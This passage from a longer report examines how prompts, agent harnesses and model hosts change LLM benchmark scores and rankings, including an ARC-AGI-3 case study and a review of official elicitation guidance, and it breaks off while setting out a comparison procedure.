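Models A and B are fictitious, so only tests of real models can show how often a new setup reverses a ranking. Several research teams have tested real models under more than one prompt or harness, and most found that scores change a lot. Rankings change less, because a setup that raises every model's score by the same amount doesn't change their order. The second-place model overtakes the leader only if it gains more than the leader by a margin larger than the original lead. Model A, for example, starts 20 tasks behind B but overtakes it, because A gains 30 more tasks from its own prompt than B gains from B's.

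Changing the harness can greatly change two models' scores without changing the gap between them. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites results from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which tests many models in more than one harness. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% in a harness built for programming and 34% in a general-purpose one, while GPT-5 scored 46% and 12%. Both models lost 34 points, so Sonnet 4.5 led by 22 points in either harness. But o4-mini lost nearly 48 points, so it dropped about 14 points relative to each of the other two.

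### Prompts optimised for each model

*Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models* (Aali, Mohsin and colleagues, 2025) tested six models on seven benchmarks, mostly of science, mathematics and medicine. It began with the usual prompts from HELM, Stanford's benchmarking framework, which ask for an answer without reasoning. It then tried the same instructions in a new format, added a request for step-by-step reasoning, and finally used two optimising programs. Both programs searched for worked examples that raised each model's score on separate practice questions, and one also searched for new instructions that did so.

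| Prompting method | Average score across models and benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Usual HELM prompt | 60.5% |
| Same instructions in a new format | 61.4% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 66.2% |
| Optimised prompts (average of two programs) | 66.3% |

When Aali and colleagues compared models by their best scores instead of their scores with the usual prompt, the average score rose by 6 points and the ranking changed on five of the seven benchmarks. Nearly all the improvement came from asking the models to reason. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, GPT-4o trailed Gemini 2.0 Flash with the usual prompt (81.1% to 84.0%) but led on best scores (90.7% to 84.2%). On a test of medical calculations, o3-mini led Claude 3.7 Sonnet by 13 points with the usual prompt but trailed by 0.6 points on best scores. The test has 1,000 questions, so a 0.6-point difference is too small to show that Claude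 was better, but chance does not explain the loss of a 13-point lead.

Both reversals also appear when every model gets the same instruction to reason step by step, so they had little to do with tailoring, and a better common prompt would have revealed them. The choice of prompt mattered for picking the best model for medical calculations, but when scores are averaged over all seven benchmarks, the six models finish in the same order under every prompting method, with o3-mini first and Qwen3 4B last. Aali and colleagues ran each test only once, and taking the best of several scores also introduces some luck.

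Sadjoli and colleagues found much larger changes when they optimised the prompts of five models. They measured the changes with Kendall's tau, which compares two rankings pair by pair. Leaving ties aside, it is

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs.

Identical rankings have a tau of 1, and opposite rankings have a tau of −1. Across eight datasets, the rankings before and after optimising the instructions had an average tau of 0.23. This means that about six of the ten pairs formed by the five models kept their order, compared with an expected five if the rankings were unrelated. Tau ranged from 0.95 for sorting user requests to −0.40 for answering questions in the role of a consultant. On GSM8K, the smaller of the two open models, with 8 billion parameters, came first after optimisation. Optimising the worked examples as well gave an average tau of 0.36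 on the three public datasets.

Tau counts a swap between two nearly equal models as heavily as a swap between two very different ones. On OpenbookQA, a set of science questions, the models were already good and optimisation brought little benefit, yet tau was −0.11, probably because the scores were so close that small changes reordered them. Sadjoli and colleagues also ran the optimising program only once for each model and dataset. A second run might have produced different prompts and changed the ranking again, so some of the movement may be due to luck in the search. All five models date from 2024 and none is a reasoning model. The researchers had to keep the models' names confidential, which makes the results difficult to reproduce.

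### Favourable prompts and real reversals

If only one model gets a good prompt, its rank can rise without any change in the model. Kostiuk and Enevoldsen (2026), in *One prompt is not enough*, showed this with embedding models, which turn texts into lists of numbers so that software can find texts with similar meanings. They ran six small models on 11 tasks with about 40 prompts each. The model bge-large ranked fifth with the default prompts, but rose to third when it got its best prompt for each task and the others kept their defaults.

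Kostiuk and Enevoldsen could put any of six models first, even the one that normally came last, by giving that model its best prompts and the others their worst. They present this as an upper limit on what someone who controls every prompt could do, not as a description of real leaderboards. But they found that most of the models' published scores were higher than the median score across the prompts. Developers may therefore already be choosing favourable prompts, perhaps just by reporting the score from whichever prompt worked best while they were building the model.

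To find out how often a ranking depends on the prompt, evaluators have to distinguish real reversals from chance ones. Li and Ni (2026), in *Measured or Real?*, did this with 15 open models of up to 7 billion parameters and four multiple-choice benchmarks. They tested all 16 combinations of four instruction wordings and four answer orders, both without worked examples and with two. For each pair of models, they averaged the scores over the 16 combinations and checked whether one model's lead was too large to be due to chance, allowing for the number of comparisons.

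| Result with and without examples | Pairs of models |
|---|---|
| Same model clearly ahead both times | 221 |
| Each model clearly ahead once | 16 |
| Too close to call at least once | 33 |

Fifteen of the 16 reversals involved the same model, Llama-3.2-3B. On ARC-Easy, a set of science questions, it led Qwen2-1.5B by 3.8 points without examples and trailed by 16.6 points with two examples, which lowered its accuracy from 89% to 68%. When Li and Ni presented the same two examples as earlier turns in the conversation instead of as text before the question, Llama's accuracy with examples rose to 89%, at least with the answer options in their original order. The format of the examples was therefore an auxiliary demand that affected one model far more than the others.

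Averaging the results with and without examples would have hidden these reversals. The average shows a clear winner for 15 of the 16 reversed pairs, and on ARC-Easy it puts Qwen2-1.5B ahead by 6.4 points. Wording mattered much less than format. Li and Ni wrote four new wordings for ARC-Easy after finishing the analysis, and only one of the 93 pairs with a consistent winner reversed. These results are the best evidence so far that most rankings stay the same under ordinary rewording, though they come from small models that only had to pick an answer letter.

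### The same models in different harnesses

Starace compared three harnesses on GAIA, a benchmark of tasks for a general assistant. One is ReAct, another divides the work between a planner, an actor and a rater, all played by the same model, and the third has the model write a complete plan before carrying anything out. These are the scores on the harder of the two levels he used, with three attempts at each of 86 questions, excluding runs that crashed because of a software fault.

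| Model | ReAct | Planner, actor and rater | Plan first, then execute |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 76% | 78% | 82% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69% | 75% | 86% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 56% | 84% | 82% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52% | 74% | 71% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31% | 51% | 24% |

When crashed runs are left out, each harness has a different leader, and Opus's score varies by 28 points. But the crashes affected only Anthropic's models and mostly happened outside ReAct. If they count as failures, Opus comes third in every harness, its score varies by 14 points, and the ranking changes only in the harness that plans first, where Gemini overtakes GPT-5.5. It seems unfair to penalise Opus for a software fault, but leaving out the crashed runs may inflate its score. The fault occurred when a model fetched web pages, so it may have removed harder questions more often than easy ones.

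The 28-point difference is also hard to attribute to how the harnesses organise the work, because ReAct had different tools from the other two. Between those two, Opus's score differs by only one point, but Haiku's differs by 26 and Gemini's by 11, so the organisation of the work does matter for some models. Starace had also switched off extended reasoning, so a harness that makes a model write a plan may have helped more than it would have with extended reasoning on.

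Starace had predicted that stronger models would depend less on the harness. Among Anthropic's three models, this was true on the easier level, where the best and worst harnesses differed by 25 points for Haiku, 13 for Sonnet and 3 for Opus. On the harder level, the differences were 26, 22 and 28 points. This may be because Opus had little room to improve on easy questions and more on hard ones. Evidence from elsewhere is also mixed. Epoch AI considers weaker models more sensitive to the harness. *Harness-Bench* (2026) ran ten models in seven harnesses on 274 tasks and found that stronger models varied less between harnesses on one measure of success (a correlation of −0.73) but not on another (+0.16).

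Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, asked directly whether different harnesses put models in the same order. They analysed 30,859 runs from 22 benchmarks and estimated how much of the variation in results had each of several causes. Let *V* be the variance due to lasting differences between models, and *W* the variance that arises because some harnesses suit some models better than others. When there are very many tasks, their measure of how well two harnesses agree about a set of models is approximately

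*V* / (*V* + *W*).

A harness that helps every model equally doesn't change *W*, the measure of agreement between rankings. *W* ranged from 0.15 on some benchmarks to 0.85 on others. At 0.85, the ranking from one harness predicts the ranking from another well, but at 0.15 it barely predicts it.

Adding tasks can't solve this problem. With unlimited tasks, a ranking that averages each model's results over *k* harnesses has a reliability of *V* / (*V* + *W*/*k*). If *V* and *W* are equal, that is 0.5 with one harness, 0.67 with two and 0.8 with four. Hardy and colleagues estimate that even an infinite number of tasks would raise the reliability of existing model rankings by at most about 0.10. Their estimates of *W* are rough because they had only two or three harnesses for each benchmark on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, and many combinations of model and harness were missing.

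A difference between harnesses can also be smaller than it looks, because scores vary even when the model and harness are supposedly the same. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026) examines the public leaderboard for SWE-bench, a set of 500 programming tasks. When the same model appeared in several harnesses, its scores typically spanned 15.6 points. But five combinations of model and harness appeared more than once, and the scores for each typically spanned 5.4 points. One combination's scores spanned 23 points, perhaps because the developers had altered the harness between submissions.

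The paper also fits a formula in which each harness adds the same amount to every model's score. The formula explains 98.9% of the variation, but this is weak evidence that harnesses almost never change the order of models. With 16 adjustable numbers and only 20 scores to explain, the formula would have fitted well almost regardless of how harnesses affect scores.

This kind of variation affects small experiments most. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports that GPT-4o tied with one Claude model in one harness, tied with a different Claude model in another, and came last in a third. The test had only 15 tasks, and scores varied by about two tasks between single trials, so the changes in order could easily be chance. In *The Harness Is the Model* (2026), a study of whether models follow banking rules, a Qwen model came first of four with 93.6% when a reviewer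 checked its work, and last with 82.1% when it could find the rules only by searching. That difference is too large to be chance, but the models ranked next to each other were too close to separate.

The harness can change the size of a lead without reversing it. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) describes a model upgrade that improved results in all three coding harnesses tested. The improvement was more than twice as large in one harness as in either of the others, and variation between repeated runs could not explain the difference. A company deciding whether to pay more for the newer model would therefore need to know which harness its staff use.

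### Evidence that rankings are stable

The most widely quoted evidence for stable rankings comes from *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026), which covers eight benchmarks, 33 harnesses and more than 70 model configurations. Its purpose was to save money by running fewer tasks. Ndzomga used results from some harnesses to choose a subset of tasks, then checked whether scores on that subset predicted models' full results in a harness that was not used to choose it. With the best selection method for each benchmark, the predicted and actual rankings had an average tau of 0.80, meaning about 90% of pairs were in the right order. The exact scores were harder to predict.

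Ndzomga tested whether a chosen half of a benchmark's tasks puts combinations of model and harness in the same order as the full benchmark. Starace cites this study as finding that rank order stays stable when the harness changes, but the study didn't test that. If model A beat B in one harness and B beat A in another, Ndzomga's method would still count the ranking as perfectly stable, as long as the half put all four combinations in the same order as the full benchmark. The study does show that a shorter benchmark can rank fixed combinations of model and harness well. This agrees with Hardy and colleagues, who found that such combinations had a reliability between 0.94 and 0.99, even on benchmarks where the ranking of the models alone was unreliable.

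Ndzomga gives a reason to expect stable rankings, which is that it is hard to design a harness that lifts a weak model above a much stronger one. Starace's results fit this. Sonnet came fourth and Haiku fifth in all three harnesses, regardless of how crashes were counted, though the order of the three stronger models was less secure.

*Model Capability Dominates* (Nitarach, 2026) gives more direct evidence from a mathematics competition with 50 problems at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b made eight attempts at each problem, and a weighted vote chose the answer. It averaged 39.3 points over 21 runs. The smaller gpt-oss-20b averaged 31.0 over three runs with the same number of attempts. Nitarach also tried prompts that told the model to start with small cases, work backwards, classify the problem or write code first, but none reliably improved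 on the original prompt.

Nitarach puts the effect of changing prompts at about two points either way, compared with eight points between the models. Some prompts lowered the score by slightly more than three points, which is still clearly less than that gap. A single run can easily make a prompt look better than it is. In the same experiment, telling the model to write code first gave 41 points in one run, which alone would have looked like an improvement, but 38 and 34 in two more.

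The contest is weaker evidence about tailored prompts. Nitarach searched mainly for prompts that suited the larger model, and nobody made a similar effort for the smaller one. The original prompt came with an established pipeline and may already have been close to the best available, leaving little room for improvement. The two models also differ greatly in size, so a reversal was never very likely. Changing the number of attempts had a larger effect than changing the prompt. When gpt-oss-20b made 32 attempts at each problem instead of eight, it had less time for each one, and its score fell from 31 to 26.

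### Which changes matter most

How far apart the models score explains much of the disagreement among these studies. On SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of programming tasks, *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* reports that the six leading models scored within 4.9 points of each other in one standard harness. A different harness that helped one model by five points more than the rest could move it from last place to first. The same change would not overturn the eight-point lead in the mathematics contest. Rankings of leading models are therefore the most likely to change with a new setup, and they are also the ones buyers and journalists care most about.

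Some changes to the setup also affect scores much more than others. Epoch AI tried different prompts and temperatures with gpt-oss on GPQA-Diamond and got average scores between 74% and 80%. With 198 questions, a score in that range has a standard error of about three points, so the differences could easily be chance. Repeated runs of the same setup varied about as much. On SWE-bench Verified, switching the harness changed GPT-5's score by up to 11 points and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15. Epoch AI concludes that the harness matters more than any other choice in setting up such a test.

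One likely reason is that the prompt for a short question only introduces the question, while a harness determines which tools a model has and what it can see at every step of a long task. An early mistake in a long task also has more chances to spoil the result. But these experiments varied the prompt only on short questions and the harness only on long tasks, so they can't separate the effect of the harness from that of task length. Changing the prompt can also affect results on short questions, as Llama's trouble with worked examples shows.

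Models trained to reason before answering seem less sensitive to prompts. In the experiments by Aali and colleagues, o3-mini gained 2.3 points between the usual prompt and its best method, while the other five models gained between 4.8 and 12.6. This makes sense because most of the benefit came from asking for reasoning, which o3-mini does anyway. However, it was the only reasoning model they tested, and it had the highest starting score. Models with similar scores can also react differently to the same change. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026), which measures safety instead of ability, found that GPT-5.2 and Mistral Large 2 were about equally safe overall, but Mistral's results varied somewhat more between harnesses. Across all the models, DeepSeek V3.2 varied the most, by an average of 27.7 points, and Gemini 3 Pro the least, by 6.1.

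Some differences come from the connection to the model rather than from the prompt or harness. Several companies may host the same open model, and Epoch AI found that the choice of host was the largest source of variation in its results. Some hosts returned empty or shortened answers, and others rejected requests when they received too many. In one case, an intermediary failed to pass on the reasoning setting, so gpt-oss performed equally well at three supposedly different reasoning levels. The Chinese company MiniMax reports that its model scored 23 points higher on a customer-service benchmark through its own interface than through a standard one. An evaluator who ran two models through different hosts could easily mistake such a fault for a difference in ability. The risk is greater with newly released models, which Epoch AI found were served less reliably.

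### What the studies have not varied

None of these studies tested a prompt optimised for one language model on other models. Sadjoli and colleagues list this as a limitation of their work. Without that test, nobody can tell whether an optimised prompt works especially well for its own model or improves results for models in general, as the instruction to reason step by step did.

*Harness-Bench* ran Kimi-K3 in Anthropic's Claude Code, where the model scored about seven points lower than the averages for that model and that harness would predict. This suggests that a provider's harness may put some competitors' models at a disadvantage, though the size of the gap depends on which other models are in the comparison. Leaving out one other model reduced the gap from seven points to six, and reduced an apparent advantage for a different combination of model and harness from 4.6 points to 1.9.

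The studies also didn't vary the elicitation budget in the way that matters most for A and B. An experiment could give several engineers the same number of days with each model, then repeat the search with different engineers to see how often the winner changes. Using optimising programs instead, as Aali and Sadjoli and their colleagues did, takes less labour, but neither team repeated the search. None of the studies tested each reasoning setting with each harness on the same long tasks, which would show whether a planning harness still helps a model that already plans for itself. Developers have since replaced the commercial models that Aali and colleagues and Starace tested with much stronger ones, and Starace's results give little reason to assume that the newer models depend less on their harnesses.

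## ARC-AGI-3: one model, two official scores

Results from the benchmark ARC-AGI-3 show that some newer models still depend heavily on the harness. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra received two official scores on it, 62.7% in one harness and 99.9% in another. The harnesses differ mainly in what information the model can keep from one move to the next.

### Games without instructions

The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) introduced a set of turn-based games that come without instructions. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, by Zeng, Wang and colleagues, explains that a model receives a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells and a list of the actions it may take. It must work out what the actions do and what counts as winning.

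A model's score depends on how many actions it needs on each level, compared with people. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes tests on about 500 members of the public. The human baseline for a level is the median number of actions among those who completed it, and a model scores 100% if it completes every level in no more than that many actions. Most people score lower than this, and OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games.

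Anyone can play the 25 public games. Official scores for leading models come from a semi-private set, which had 55 games in June. ARC Prize calls it semi-private because the games must pass through AI companies' servers during a test, so some could leak. A score on one set is a poor guide to the score on the other. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model released in July, scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private ones in the same harness, even though ARC Prize says the public games are harder and expects models to score lower on them.

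### What each harness keeps

When the benchmark launched in March, the official tests used the same system prompt for every model and no custom harnesses. The news site The Decoder reported that ARC Prize wanted to measure the model's general intelligence, not the intelligence of people who build software for a particular task.

ARC Prize now calls its minimal harness the Standard harness. It lets a model carry forward any notes it chooses to write. OpenAI found in July that the official harness also showed the model its past moves but discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters.

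The Provider Adapter harness uses memory features designed by the model's provider. It keeps the model's reasoning between moves, even though outsiders can't read that reasoning, and it summarises a long history (compaction) instead of cutting off the beginning.

Suppose a model works out on move 12 that a red tile opens a door, and decides to fetch a key before stepping on it. On move 13, it still has this reasoning if it is using the Provider Adapter, but the Standard harness gives it only what it wrote down. If it wrote only "went left", it will have to work out what the tile does again.

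Even the Standard setup has changed. ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* announced a new prompt that explicitly invites models to carry information forward. ARC Prize did not retest the six models it had already tested, because of the estimated $40,000 cost, so their scores may be too low to compare with later ones.

### The dispute in July

Before OpenAI objected to the harness, ARC Prize tried to find out why models failed. For *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize staff wrote a winning strategy for each public game and had AI coding tools compare it with the models' recorded reasoning. This method could show what mistakes the models made, but not whether they would have made them in another harness.

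On 24 July, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 set a record of 30.2%. ARC Prize tested it at only one reasoning setting because the testing window was short, according to *Claude Opus 5* (2026). Five days later, OpenAI published its objection to the harness. Sol had spent a long time on each move and made little progress, and OpenAI concluded that much of its confusion came from having to work out the game again every turn. When OpenAI retained Sol's reasoning and turned on compaction, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, with about a sixth as much output.

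The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compared GPT-5.6 Sol's 38.3% with Opus 5's 30.2%. GPT-5.6 Sol's score came from the public games with OpenAI's settings, while Opus 5's came from the semi-private games in the official harness. The comparison therefore doesn't show which model was better, or even which would have scored higher if both had used the same harness.

ARC Prize first replied that its official scores leave out provider-specific settings to keep the comparison fair. Its co-founder François Chollet then said he would not allow harnesses made for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format, but would accept general settings that every user of a provider's interface can turn on. He acknowledged that using different settings for different providers creates "a potential parity issue", but considered this acceptable if ARC Prize clearly reported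 the settings and costs.

People also disputed whether the official harness had treated providers alike. According to The Decoder, the question was whether ARC Prize had used an older, OpenAI-style interface that lacked features Claude's interface already offered. If it had, Sol could have lost information between moves that Opus 5 kept, even though both received the same prompt. The Decoder's account doesn't settle the question, but ARC Prize publishes the harness's code, so a critic could check what each model received on each move.

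### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

In September, ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra on the semi-private games in both harnesses, at six reasoning settings. The table gives costs to the nearest $100.

| Reasoning setting | Standard score | Adapter score | Standard cost | Adapter cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
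| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

The adapter gave a higher score for less money at every setting. For games that Astra solved in both harnesses at the same reasoning setting, the adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens and were about 3.7 times as fast.

The 99.9% is the best of six scores, and ARC Prize's policy is to run each test only once, so the differences among the adapter scores could easily be due to chance. Chance is much less likely to explain the difference between the two harnesses, which is at least 35 points in every row.

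ARC Prize says the Standard harness shows how models compare under one minimal interface, while the adapter shows how well a model does with the memory features its provider designed for it. ARC Prize promised to report both kinds of result and label them clearly.

Some accounts of the scores left out the labels. The launch announcement, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, gave only the 99.9% in its opening summary. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* says that many reports, including its own, compared this figure with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. The like-for-like comparison is between 7.8% and 62.7%, a gain of 55 points instead of 92, which is still very large for two months.

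The budget was not fixed either. ARC Prize's testing policy caps spending at $10,000 per run, but all 12 of Astra's runs cost more, so readers can't assume that every model on the leaderboard had as large a budget.

### Which model leads now

By November, OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5.2. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% in the Standard harness and 100% with the adapter. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gave Fable 5.2's score in the Standard harness as 79% in November, while *ARC Prize 2026* gives it as 81.2% in December. The higher figure may come from another run or reasoning setting.

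ARC Prize's *Results* lists Fable 5.2 at 97.72% without naming the harness. This is very probably an adapted score too, because the same table gives the adapted scores for GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The same column also includes Sol's Standard score of 7.78%, so a reader who treats the column as a ranking will repeat the mistake that TNW corrected.

| Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
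|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% (harness inferred) |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

Fable 5.2 leads in the first column and GPT-6.2 Astra in the second, so the order reverses as it did for the fictitious models A and B. But Fable's lead is more informative. If the semi-private set still has 55 games and each counts equally, one game is worth about 1.8 points. Fable's lead in the Standard harness is then about six games, or five if its score was 79%. GPT-6.2 Astra's lead with the adapter is little more than one game, and GPT-6 Astra's adapted scores varied by more than that between reasoning settings.

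The score also has a ceiling, because a model gets no extra credit for using fewer actions than the human baseline. With the adapter, GPT-6 Astra used 51.7% fewer actions per level than that baseline on average. Two models could both score 100% even if one needed twice as many actions as the other, though comparing their action counts directly might still distinguish them.

The evidence therefore indicates that Fable 5.2 leads when models must rely on their own notes, though one run each is a weak basis for estimating the size of the lead. When each model has its provider's memory features, the benchmark no longer separates the best models.

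### Is memory part of the ability?

Astra performs worse when it has to do without its earlier reasoning, but this requirement is an auxiliary demand only if it is independent of the ability being tested. That depends on what ARC-AGI-3 is supposed to test, and descriptions differ. In September, ARC Prize listed exploration, modelling, goal-setting, and planning and execution. Faisal's account of the December results gives the organisers' list as goal acquisition, planning, memory and exploration.

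The human tests give a good reason to treat the loss of reasoning as an auxiliary demand. Players could remember their reasoning from one move to the next, and ARC Prize's policy is to try to replicate the same procedure for people and AI. In this respect, the adapter comes closer to the human conditions than the Standard harness does. But neither harness matches them exactly, since the players had no scratch pad and the Standard harness lets models keep written notes.

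ARC Prize argues for the Standard harness on the grounds that the model should decide what to preserve. It believes that a future artificial general intelligence, which it defines as a system that can learn any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can, should be able to solve the games under these conditions. Taking good notes is a skill, and Astra is quite good at it. It invented a shorthand for the positions of objects, the state of each mechanism and the steps of its plans.

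But someone can be quick to learn a game and bad at writing down what she has learned. The Standard harness tests both skills together, so a low score doesn't show which one the model lacks. The adapter makes writing things down much less important, so the adapted score is better evidence of how well a model learns new games, even though it no longer separates the leading models.

Astra's scores at different reasoning settings fit this interpretation. More reasoning generally helped a lot in the Standard harness but made almost no difference with the adapter, as one would expect if Astra had to spend much of its reasoning in the Standard harness on recovering what it had already worked out. Oddly, it scored 35.2% in the Standard harness with no reasoning and 17.5% with a little. Perhaps without private reasoning it wrote more of its thinking in the notes, which the harness kept. A single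 run at each setting isn't enough to confirm this.

An evaluator could examine note-taking more directly by starting Astra and Fable 5.2 from the same mid-game position with the same notes. If Fable's lead shrank, the quality of its notes would probably explain part of the lead.

### Does the adapter give anything away?

ARC Prize and OpenAI say the adapter contains no rules, strategies or solutions. It preserves the model's earlier observations and reasoning. OpenAI already used both features in ChatGPT and Codex, so it did not design them for these games. It recommended them after seeing Sol fail on the public games, but Astra's 99.9% came from the semi-private set.

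Weaker models' results are further evidence that memory doesn't supply the answers. Sol reached only 38.3% on the public games with both features on. In May, ARC Prize tried OpenClaw, a general-purpose harness, with memory and the ability to run code. It scored 5.2%, according to ARC Prize's *OpenClaw leads official ARC-AGI-3 community leaderboard*.

Neither harness can prevent a model from benefiting from what it learned in training. The Decoder reports that Guanghan Ning tested Opus 5 on Witness, his private set of puzzle games. Its improvement over its predecessor, Opus 4.8, was far smaller than on ARC-AGI-3. Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of a puzzle with common mechanics before its first move, but it did worse than Opus 4.8 when a game combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks this pattern is consistent with training on similar games, though his test can't show what Anthropic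 trained the model on. Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize replied that the results don't rule out a broader improvement in reasoning.

### Harnesses from outside teams

Some outside harnesses do much more than preserve a model's memory. Researchers at Duke University wrote one by hand for the public games. The Decoder reported that Claude Opus 4.6, using this harness, scored 97.1% on a game the researchers knew and 0% on an unfamiliar one. The harness evidently helped with the first game in a way that didn't carry over to the second. This is the main reason to distrust a high score from a harness developed on the test games.

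Zeng and colleagues' harness, Schema, is more general. It has the model write a program that describes how the game works, check the program's predictions against what has happened so far, and use the program to plan. On the public games, Sol scored 13.3% in the official harness, 38.3% with OpenAI's settings and 95.4% with Schema. Memory therefore seems to account for only part of the improvement a harness can produce.

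Schema's score of about 99% with Claude models combines results from two models. Opus 4.8 played every game first. If it scored below 80 on a game, the stronger Claude Fable 5 replayed it, and the higher score counted. This rule raises scores even if the second model is no better than the first. If each model has a 70% chance of a perfect score on any game and otherwise scores zero, a second independent attempt at the failed games raises the expected total from 70% to 91%. Sol's 95.4% came from a similar rule, with the rerun at a higher reasoning setting.

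Schema also includes instructions for investigating a game. These need not contain any game's rules, but they mean that people have supplied part of the method for building a model of an unfamiliar game and planning with it, two of the abilities ARC Prize wants to test. In another harness, PRO-LONG, Astra could run code and built its own tools as it played. In a maze game, it first wrote a program to find paths, then added others for fighting and for predicting where patrols would move. ARC Prize still treats the result as the combined performance of the model and its tools, even though Astra wrote the game-specific software itself.

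Strands Agents, which makes a general-purpose harness, reports a score of 99.95% with Opus 5 and compares it with the official 30.16%. It argues that the difference shows how much intelligence goes unused without a harness. But the official score came from the semi-private games, and outside teams can ordinarily play only the public ones, so the gap of nearly 70 points probably reflects the different games as well as the harness.

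Even a harness built for the competition can leave the model to discover a game's rules. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system in which an open-source model tests guesses about the rules in short bursts of moves. It saves confirmed rules, rejected guesses and useful scripts in files it can consult later. Frieder did not train the model on the test games, and the system scored 75.56 on the competition's public leaderboard. The score suggests that notes can preserve much of what a model needs if the harness organises them well, though Frieder attributes the result to many choices in design and training.

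Chollet's distinction would exclude Frieder's system from the comparison of general-purpose models because Frieder built it for the benchmark. That rule is reasonable for a leaderboard, but it doesn't show whether a harness gives the model answers. Testing on new games is a better way to find out. ARC Prize accepts an outside system's score only after running the system on the semi-private games and getting a result within 15 points of the public score. Schema's results have not been through this check. A harness that relied on knowledge of particular public games would probably fail it, but one that supplied a good general method could pass.

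## Designing and reporting a fair comparison

Official guidance on testing language models focuses on eliciting what a single model can do. It is less useful for comparing two models that need different prompts, so evaluators must work out part of that procedure themselves.

### What official guidance asks for

The US standards agency NIST released a draft of its guidance, AI 800-2, for public comment in January 2026. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) lists the draft's four principles for designing a test: comparability, external validity, cost control and performance optimisation, which is NIST's term for elicitation. Comparability and optimisation conflict for models such as A and B, because the prompts that suit them are different.

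The International Network's July 2026 guidance builds on the NIST draft. The Network asks evaluators to choose how far to standardise prompts based on the purpose of the test, and to record every setting they tried, including those they discarded, so that others can judge whether the final test was fair to the model. The guidance has no rule for dividing elicitation effort between two models, and it doesn't cover AI agents or the interpretation of results.

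The AI Security Institute's protocol is for finding the upper limit of one model's abilities. Researchers who follow it establish a baseline, run a pilot study, guard against leaks of test data, and report the techniques that failed as well as those that worked. These steps make elicitation experiments easier to compare, but the protocol doesn't cover how to rank models.

The European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) covers providers of general-purpose models that could cause harm on a very large scale. The code is voluntary, and providers may show in other ways that they comply with the law (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), companies that sign must use at least state-of-the-art elicitation. Their methods must minimise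 the risk of underestimating the model and match both what likely attackers could do and how people are expected to use the model.

Two providers can both meet these requirements while testing only their own models, and still publish scores that aren't comparable. In hacking tests in 2025, OpenAI allowed GPT-5 to make 12 attempts at some tasks, while Google DeepMind allowed Gemini 2.5 Pro between 10 and 50. A model that succeeds in 10% of independent attempts at a task would solve it at least once 72% of the time with 12 attempts and more than 99% with 50.

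The documents differ on how hard to search for a good setup. The EU code requires state-of-the-art methods unless a less advanced one can conclusively rule out the risk, and the AI Security Institute aims to try every prompting technique that might help. The International Network wants only as much elicitation as the purpose requires, and warns that a search can overstate a model's ability by fitting the setup too closely to the practice items. Most of this difference comes from the documents' purposes, since the EU code and the AI Security Institute focus mainly on danger.

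Published guidance conflicts on how to handle failures in the final test. The International Network tells evaluators not to look at the final items while they are still adjusting the setup. METR tells them to fix "spurious" failures, such as a refusal or a badly formatted answer, even during the final test, and allows them to count such a run as a success. METR wants the score to show what a model could do after a little more work, which makes sense in a test for danger. In a comparison, however, repairing ten of model A's failures and none of model B's gives A ten extra successes. Evaluators who allow repairs should apply one written rule to both models and report the scores with and without repairs. METR describes its recommendations as informed guesses, and had not yet carried out a full evaluation by this method when it published them.

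### A procedure for comparing A and B

Suppose that each of the 100 tasks asks a model to find the fault in a short computer program, and that the scores are the same as before. An evaluator could compare A and B in four steps before writing her report:

1. Define the ability and the permitted help. She decides to test whether a model can find faults by reading a program. A prompt may explain the answer format, number the lines or ask for step-by-step reasoning. It may not list common faults, and the model may not run the program or go online. Smith (2026), in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices for Automated AI Benchmark*, reports that the NIST draft treats internet access as a particularly important choice, partly because models may look up the answers.
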